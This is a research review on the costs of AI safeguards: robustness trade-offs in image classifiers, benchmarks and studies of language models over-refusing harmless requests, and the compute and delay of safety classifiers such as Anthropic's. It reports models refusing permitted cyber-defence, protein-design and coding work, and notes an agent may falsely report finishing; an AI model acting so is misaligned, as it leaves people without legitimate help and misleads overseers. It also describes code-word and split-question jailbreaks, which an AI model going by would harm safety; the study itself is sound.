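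The classifier in the proof is also impossible to build, because it would need every possible cat picture. A developer has only a sample, and a new cat picture may be closer to a stored truck picture than to any stored cat picture.

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly, but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The network was both accurate and robust on the images used to train it, but neither property generalized well to new images.

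A standard remedy for such overfitting is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout also raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy, from 95.85% to 96.66%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two narrowed from 4.0 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy with TRADES and dropout was 86.43%, more than seven points below the ordinary network.

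### Too little data as the cause

If robust networks fail mainly on new images, more data should help. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs when data are scarce, even if every example it adds is correctly labeled.

Training on an additional correct example can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁, and that a learner is looking for a rule of the form y = ax₁ + bx₂. When data are scarce, many rules fit, so the learner picks the one with the smallest coefficients. With no relevant examples, it sets both a and b to zero, which happens to be right for b. If it then receives one correct example, in which x₁, x₂ and y all equal 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are a = ½ and b = ½. The estimate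 of a has improved, but b is now wrong. If x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁ in ordinary inputs, the learner's predictions get worse overall.

Adversarial training adds many perturbed examples clustered around the training images, which can push a network to fit fine local detail at the expense of the broad pattern. With enough data, the network would learn the broad pattern too. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images.

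Earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues seemed to show the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it as the training set grew. The two findings can both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a separate proof that the gap can first grow with more data and then shrink to nothing against a weak attacker, but never closes against an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer.

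Labelled images are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled images. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to label many unlabelled ones, then trains a new model adversarially on both sets. The machine-made labels keep the new model's answers close to the ordinary model's across a wide range of images, while the adversarial training makes it give the same answer when an image changes slightly.

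For linear regression, they prove that this removes the trade-off. The robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and attacks do not increase it. The proof assumes that the true rule is linear, the labels contain no noise, the permitted changes never alter the correct answer, and unlabelled data is unlimited.

CIFAR-10 meets none of these conditions exactly. With 500,000 unlabelled images, the results were:

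| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled images only | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, labelled images only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training beat adversarial training on both measures. But the extra images also raise the ordinary model's accuracy, to 96.4%, so that is the fair baseline. On that basis, robust self-training cut the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. Under milder attacks, where the attacker could only rotate and shift the picture, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy, and robust self-training raised it from 94.6% to 95.8%.

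Raghunathan and colleagues also argue, more simply, that a classifier both accurate and robust must exist because people are an example. Researchers choose attack limits so that people do not notice the changes. This argument is persuasive for small changes but less so at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of eight levels, where some of the attacked images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues no longer fitted their labels. Part of the accuracy loss at that limit may be unavoidable even for a perfect learner.

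Tsipras and colleagues' proof that some tasks force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy therefore still holds, but nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs is one of those tasks. The experiments suggest that better methods and more data can recover part of the lost accuracy. A developer who must train a model now, with limited images, still has to accept the rest of the loss.

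### How large the loss has been

Papers on robust models usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of an undefended equivalent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The models are divided into four tracks by dataset and the limit on the attacker.

Bunzel compared each defended model with several baselines. Some come from public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers: the best model, the median model, the median of the top ten, and the best model available by the year the defended model appeared. Another is an ordinary model with the same architecture (network design). The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

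| Track | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 levels per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
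| ImageNet, up to 4 levels per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The loss on ImageNet is 8.5 points against an ordinary model with the same architecture and 17.9 points against the best ordinary model. The larger figure includes both the effect of adversarial training and the gap between older or smaller networks and the best ones available. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who has already chosen a network and is deciding whether to defend it, while the larger applies to a customer who could buy any classifier on the market. Fenaux and colleagues reported averages that suggested a loss of about four points on ImageNet, but they compared defended models with a weaker set of ordinary ones.

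Comparing each defended model with the best ordinary classifier of the same year, instead of the best overall, makes almost no difference. Ordinary classifiers had already reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2019, so the record was about the same for nearly every defended model.

Matching by architecture is also imperfect, because many robust networks use designs whose accuracy without a defence nobody has published. Bunzel therefore substituted a related design, or proxy, for 94 of the 184 models with a match. One common robust design, WideResNet-70-16, has 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Its proxy has 40 layers at eight times the standard width and scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with 28 layers at ten times the standard width scores 96.0%, so the proxy probably understates the 70-layer design's accuracy without a defence, and therefore the loss.

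On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the proxies seem to err in the other direction and overstate the gap. The stated gap for the most robust model implies that its proxy has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the proxy's score on the much easier CIFAR-10. Common ordinary designs score about 73% to 81% on CIFAR-100. The average from exact matches, 14.0 points, is safer than 17.5, though it rests on only ten models.

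Amini and colleagues used MeanSparse to produce the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. No score has been published for the same architecture with ordinary training, but the gap would be less than two points if measured against the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for the somewhat smaller WideResNet-70-16.

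More robust models on the leaderboard also tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the main track average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98. This is consistent with the TRADES results, in which a single network loses one kind of accuracy as it gains the other. Researchers with larger networks, more data and better methods can improve both, but they then face the same trade-off from a higher starting point. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published defended models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so the figures don't cover later defences.

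### Combining two classifiers

Of the 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 track, MixedNUTS comes closest to the record accuracy of ordinary models on clean images, trailing it by 4.27 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so no single network has to classify both clean and attacked images well.

A simple version of the idea takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities, with 60% of the weight on the robust one. Suppose that, on an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust classifier gives "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 98%. The combined probability of "cat" is 66%, so the answer is correct. An attacker then alters the picture so that the ordinary classifier gives "dog" 100%. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 90%, the combined probability of "cat" is 54% and the answer is still correct.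 If it gives "cat" only 80%, the combined probability falls to 48% and the attack succeeds.

The hybrid therefore works best when the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS adjusts how the hybrid combines the two classifiers' scores and needs no further training. The hybrid loses less accuracy but uses more computing power, because the developer still has to obtain both classifiers and run both on every image.

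### Language models

Safety training could also reduce a language model's general ability, but the percentages for image classifiers are no guide to how much. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, a robust classifier is less accurate because it must stop using features that help it find the right answer. A language model can learn to refuse requests for a poison recipe, however the user words them, without giving up anything it uses to solve equations. But training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other work, so a change meant to affect refusals can also make the model worse at mathematics or programming.

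The baseline is easier to find for language models than for image classifiers, because developers usually add safety training after general training and can give the same model the same tests before and after. But if a model refuses a question in a biology test, the test counts that as a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered correctly. A fall in the score may therefore reflect lost ability or over-refusal, and developers can separate the two only by counting refusals.

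A safety classifier that runs outside the model avoids the first problem because it does not change the model's weights. Any answer it lets through unchanged is as accurate as it would have been without the classifier.

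## Refusals of harmless requests

A safeguard can block harmless requests even if it leaves a language model's other answers unchanged. This over-refusal can happen because a model trained to refuse learns the wrong signs of a harmful request, or because a separate filter blocks requests that it scores as only slightly suspicious.

### How models and filters come to refuse too much

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training also links refusal to anything else those requests share, such as vocabulary. If "kill" appears in the training data mostly in requests for help with violence, the model can get nearly all of those examples right by treating the word as a reason to refuse. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example and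 warns that strengthening safety training to catch more toxic requests may also make the model refuse many more that only look toxic.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to harmless wording in the harmful training examples. The researchers removed only the words that showed harmful intent from harmful training requests and called what was left "refusal triggers". For example, a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house might be reduced to "a step-by-step guide". In the model's internal activations, the harmless requests it refused lay closer to these triggers than the harmless requests it answered did.

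The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. These refusals often open with a stock apology and then give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on both parts refused more harmless requests than models trained on the reasons alone. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the apology with a neutral phrase that did not mention safety, so the fixed opening itself seems to be part of the cause.

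A filter can learn the same misleading cues, and its developer may also set a low threshold for blocking on purpose. Suppose one in fifty requests with a certain score is harmful. A developer who blocks at that score knowingly refuses 49 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped, which may be reasonable if the harmful one could do great damage. Requests that are probably harmless but blocked for this reason form a safety margin.

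### The first benchmarks

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings, such as "coke", and another is about violence in video games or sport. The test also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, written by changing as few words as possible. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

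Some models were tested both with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. The table counts both full and partial refusals.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36.0% |
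| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games. The safety prompt made Mistral 7B refuse far more unsafe questions, but also about twelve times as many safe ones. GPT-4 did well on both sets, so a model can refuse nearly all unsafe requests without refusing most safe ones. GPT-4's mistakes were concentrated in questions about the private details of fictional characters, and it fully refused more than half of those.

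Some of these refusals may do more good than harm. Röttger and colleagues point out that attackers can easily jailbreak a model that helps with anything set in a novel or video game.

The XSTest questions soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of new ones. A model with few safeguards produced harmful requests and rewrote each as five that sound harmful but are not. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe requests and, for comparison, 600 toxic ones. About 1,000 of the safe requests form a hard subset that several leading models had refused.

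Among 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The earliest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard safe requests. The latest refused 12.7% of them, but only 62% of the toxic ones.

The trade-off between safety and over-refusal varied by model. When the system prompt included an instruction to give safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more toxic requests and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the figures were about 20% and 10%.

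Refusal rates on the hard subset are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues selected requests that models had refused. Some of the refusals may also be correct. In a worked example, the researchers estimate that if 10% of requests were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed could still be toxic. They believe the true starting share was below 10%. But 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 requests, which is more than the whole hard subset, and toxic requests may be concentrated there because models are especially likely to refuse them.

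### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models answer nearly every request in the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports this from an August 2026 test of six models on 7,664 requests from ten public collections. The hard subset of OR-Bench still produced refusals. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of that subset's requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore have removed only about a quarter of these refusals.

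Models can refuse far more requests in specialised work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests in May 2026. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote the requests in sets of three. Each set has the same task for a human protein with no known security concern, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They call the last group dual-use, because the same work could serve research or a weapon. All the models received the same requests, but their refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

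A high refusal rate does not show that a model can tell risky requests from safe ones. To measure that ability, Weidener and colleagues used a score called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, about 95%. Since the three groups are the same size, it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless requests, and its J cannot be much above 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more dual-use requests, so the drop came from refusing more harmless ones. A weakness of J is that it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though these requests described legitimate research.

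Models can refuse few questions even on a sensitive subject. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the military-law questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.1%. But refusals tended to involve questions with serious consequences, such as how to treat detainees.

Models also refuse requests unrelated to any dangerous subject. In April 2026, *1GC-7RC*, a test of AI agents on research tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check. It then refused to edit them and could make no progress. Opus 4.7 still refused in one run after the researchers added a note to every agent's instructions explaining whose files they were.

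*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models harmless choices between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the tasks. The researchers could not find the cause, because the safety filter's refusals include no explanation, and they left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis.

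### Refusals of cyber defenders

People who defend computer systems have to discuss the same tools and methods as the people who attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, studied how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B handle this overlap. They examined the models' responses to 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working systems against professional attackers.

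The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were most common for tasks that matter greatly in a real attack:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (securing a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But the words alone do not explain the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and another to predict them from the attack words and any claim of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572. The models therefore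 seem to react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the blue team (the defending side), were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. When the researchers rewrote these requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The highest rate, 50%, was for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack words.

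Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation marks a request as sensitive, or that it resembles the false credentials common in jailbreaks. Anyone can type such a claim, so it is weak evidence of authorisation. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, proposes that the system supply authorisation as a separate signal, which an attacker could not add by typing. He also reports that models were somewhat more likely to help when students described damage already under way, though this effect disappeared if the request included attack words or a claim of authorisation.

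The sample includes no attackers, so it shows how often the models refused defenders but not whether the same refusals would have stopped attackers, or how many attacks a more permissive model would have assisted. The models date from 2024, so their refusal rates may not apply to current models.

The researchers probably overcounted refusals. They searched each response for phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", either of which could easily appear in a helpful explanation of malware. In a check of 200 responses, this search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. The error may be largest for the tasks with the highest reported refusal rates, because answers about malware and vulnerabilities naturally include warnings. This error could therefore explain some of the difference between tasks, and between requests with and without attack words.

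Some of the comparisons also rest on few cases. The published percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained attack words, and the 50% rate is consistent with five refusals out of ten. The requests without attack words were different requests from different students and may have been for easier or less sensitive tasks, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. The rewritten requests are better evidence because each kept the original task. But only about 130 requests claimed authorisation, so the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% is roughly eleven fewer refusals.

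Campbell and colleagues argue that such refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can choose models without safeguards while defenders usually have to use models their organisations approve. The disadvantage could be greater for automated defence, because a student can rephrase a request or do the work by hand, but an agent may stop or falsely report that it has finished.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly harmless requests

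Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, simply because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it stops 0.9 harmful ones on average and blocks 50 of the 99,999 harmless ones. That is about 55 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general:

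Harmless requests blocked per harmful one = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Catching every harmful request would reduce the ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked from 55 to 50. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would reduce it to between five and six. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the original filter would block about one harmless request for every two harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and the true share of harmful requests differs between products.

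How disruptive a filter seems depends on whether its mistakes are counted per request, per session or per job. A filter that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests blocks one in 2,000. If its mistakes were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless requests in a session would have about a 1% chance of at least one being blocked. An agent that sent 1,000 to complete a job would have a 39% chance, and a single refusal can end the job.

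Wrongful blocks tend to cluster by conversation and by subject. One flagged message can block the rest of a conversation, so a few conversations may account for many of the blocks. If biology research made up 0.5% of all requests and every wrongful block fell within it, a filter that blocked 0.05% of all harmless requests would block 10% of biologists' harmless requests. This is one reason a developer can measure very few extra refusals in ordinary conversations, as Anthropic did with its improved filter, while researchers in a sensitive field find the same kind of safeguard hard to work with.

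### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, which often depends on a purpose the model cannot check. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The paper illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

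OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then lets the model practise and scores each response:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety rules scores 0 for safety, so it earns no reward, however useful it is. For example, if a bare refusal and a general explanation both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the explanation 0.6, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. The model therefore learns to explain what it safely can. OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illegal activity. They used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model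 still refuses anyone who states a harmful purpose.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the answers. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise identical models, one with the new method and one with refusal training. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and answers to both ambiguous and harmless requests slightly more helpful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, some of them harmless, it was about as safe as refusal training and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who compared answers about illegal activity found the new model's more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

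GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with the new method, also beat o3 on both safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in many other ways. When the models gave unsafe answers about biological risks, the grader rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 42.7% of o3's.

The results are better evidence of safer, more useful responses to ambiguous requests than of fewer refusals of harmless ones. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the new method was slightly less safe than refusal training, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less harmful. The experiments graded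 single answers, so they do not show whether an attacker could piece together dangerous instructions from several general answers.

Later research has tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations while it is running so that it explains its refusals and suggests something constructive. This may make a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but the user still doesn't get the answer.

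Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to measure. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged and left out important parts when answering dual-use protein questions. A count of refusals does not include these answers, even when they omit what a legitimate researcher needed.

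## The computing cost and delay of defences at run time

Running a safety classifier takes computing power and can delay the response. The delay can be small even when the classifier uses a lot of computing power, because a server can check one part of a response while the model writes the next.

### One request through a filtered system

In the system that Anthropic described in January 2025, an input classifier scores the whole prompt and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the model writes its response one token at a time. After each token, an output classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the response. A harmless answer, such as one about storing bleach safely, should finish without the user noticing either classifier.

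Most chatbots stream their responses, showing each word as soon as the model has written it. The system cannot take back words the user has already read, so the developer must decide how much text to hold back, or buffer, until a check is complete. Buffering more text reduces how much of a harmful response can get out, but it makes users wait longer. When Anthropic tested its prototype, a software fault also let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. Because of this fault, one tester's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

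Checking a response many times also gives the classifier more chances to block a harmless one. Most training data label only complete responses. If a developer applies the label "harmful" to every token of a harmful response, the classifier learns to flag harmless openings too. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a classifier that scores every token. In one test, the classifier trained on such labels wrongly flagged 137 harmless responses and missed 10 harmful ones. After the researchers adjusted the labels by estimating where the harm began in each response, it wrongly flagged 38 harmless responses but missed 31 harmful ones.

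### How long the user waits

The time a user waits for a complete response has two parts:

Total time = time to first token + number of further tokens × time per token

Checking the prompt can delay the first token, and checking the response can slow the generation of the rest. Wei and colleagues measured both effects when using their classifier with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token appeared after 127.2 milliseconds instead of 103.5. A response of 1,024 tokens took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12.4%, or about 2.3 milliseconds per token.

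Someone reading along would hardly notice the slowdown, because even 47 tokens per second, the slower speed, is much faster than people read. A program that needs the complete response before continuing would wait 2.4 seconds longer each time. The test ran one request at a time on one graphics processor, so the delay may differ on commercial servers that handle many requests together.

If the classifier runs alongside the model, the delay depends on which of them is faster. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

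ρ = time the classifier needs for a decision / time the model needs for a token

If a classifier finishes checking each token before the model produces the next one, the system can stop a harmful response without slowing down harmless ones. For example, a classifier that needs 10 milliseconds per token can keep up with a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token, but not with one that takes 5. Speeding up a model can therefore cause a check that added no noticeable delay to start adding one.

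A developer can also check less often. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check the response at the end of each sentence or similar short chunk, using a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. The researchers simulated the delay for a typical response of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and compared three ways of scheduling the checks:

| Schedule | Checks per response | Time added to the complete response | When the user first sees checked text |
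|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1 | 36 ms | After the whole response |
| Model pauses for each check | 16 | 576 ms | After the first chunk |
| Model writes the next chunk during each check | 16 | 36 ms | After the first chunk |

At 80 tokens per second, the model takes 125 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so it finishes before the next chunk is ready, and only the last check adds to the total time. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fall slightly further behind with each chunk, and the added time grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

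These figures leave out the wait for the first words. At 80 tokens per second, an unfiltered chatbot could show the first token 12.5 milliseconds after the model starts writing. With sentence buffering, the user waits for the first chunk and its check, about 161 milliseconds in all. With a single check at the end of the response, the wait is just over two seconds.

Running the checks in parallel hides their delay but does not reduce the computation they need. Yu and colleagues run their classifier 16 times per response instead of once, and each run has to take account of the prompt and all the text so far. Stopping harmful responses early saves between 64 and 451 tokens per response on their five test collections, but this has little effect on total computation if nearly all requests are harmless.

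Classifiers that read the protected model's own activations can be much smaller, because the model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. Wei and colleagues' classifier adds 15.6 million trainable parameters, yet on four of five test collections it detected harmful responses during streaming better than four separate guard models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. *PGuard* (2026), which also uses activations, reports an added delay below 2.4% on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Such small classifiers tend to add proportionally less computation and delay as the protected model grows.

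### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests show how far a developer can reduce these costs. In the early prototype, each filter was as large as the model it guarded, because Anthropic built the filters from that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic also set the thresholds to favour catching attacks over answering harmless requests, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

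For the improved version, Anthropic built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and expanded its written list of permitted content. It then set limits on wrongful refusals and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, on one public set of multi-turn conversations, the refusal rate with the filter could be at most half a percentage point higher than the unguarded model's.

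The resulting system used 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also tried instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier without special training, but this used more computing and refused more ordinary conversations.

When Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. A developer who shrinks the classifier to save computing must therefore usually let more attacks through or refuse more harmless requests, unless the classifier improves in some other way.

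The 0.38-point increase also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the improved method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The 23.7% is an estimate of computing cost and does not measure delay. It is based on the cost per token for a sample of real queries and assumes that the classifiers run efficiently.

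### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026 Anthropic published a second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++. Further testing had revealed two ways around the older filters. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, which made the prompt look harmless. Or they could tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, which made the response look harmless. The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier only the response, so neither had the context needed to detect these attacks.

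Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It checks the prompt on its own first, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts as they had with the older design. But the exchange classifier used 50% more computing, because it checked responses with a Haiku-sized model, while the older design had used a smaller one.

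To reduce that cost, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. The average cost is:

Cost per exchange = c₁ + q × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the costly one, and q is the share of exchanges passed on. Anthropic's cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the costly one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the average cost is:

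1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The cheap classifier accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77% of the total, even though it costs much less per exchange.

When the first classifier, which uses little compute, flags a harmless request, the request gets an extra check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set the classifier's threshold low. An attack that it misses never reaches the better classifier, so Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks collected in its testing.

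The cascade system cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier alone. Much of this saving came from rebuilding the costly classifier from a newer model with more efficient software, which Anthropic reports reduced the cost by a factor of three on its own. The cascade would then account for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and the difference is perhaps because Anthropic rounded the published figures.

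Passing on fewer exchanges could not have saved much more, because average compute would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333 even if the lightweight classifier passed on none. Anthropic needed a way to screen all the traffic with much less compute.

It found one in the linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

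Score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplications and additions. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

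A classifier this simple needs careful training. A single odd token can produce a high score, so Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a similar running average in the finished system. Harmful responses can also begin harmlessly, so training gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The probe is then penalised only slightly for giving a harmless opening a low score.

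On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores caught more attacks than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This matches the saving Anthropic reports.

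OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Anthropic's paper, but its fast biology classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. Sorting by topic is simpler than looking for signs of an attack, but it also sends harmless biology questions to the second stage, which takes more computing.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that buys access to a model over the internet cannot add one itself. Activations also differ from model to model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each release.

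### How much the second generation improved

Anthropic compares four of its systems, setting the computing overhead of the older design at 100:

| System | Relative computing overhead | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
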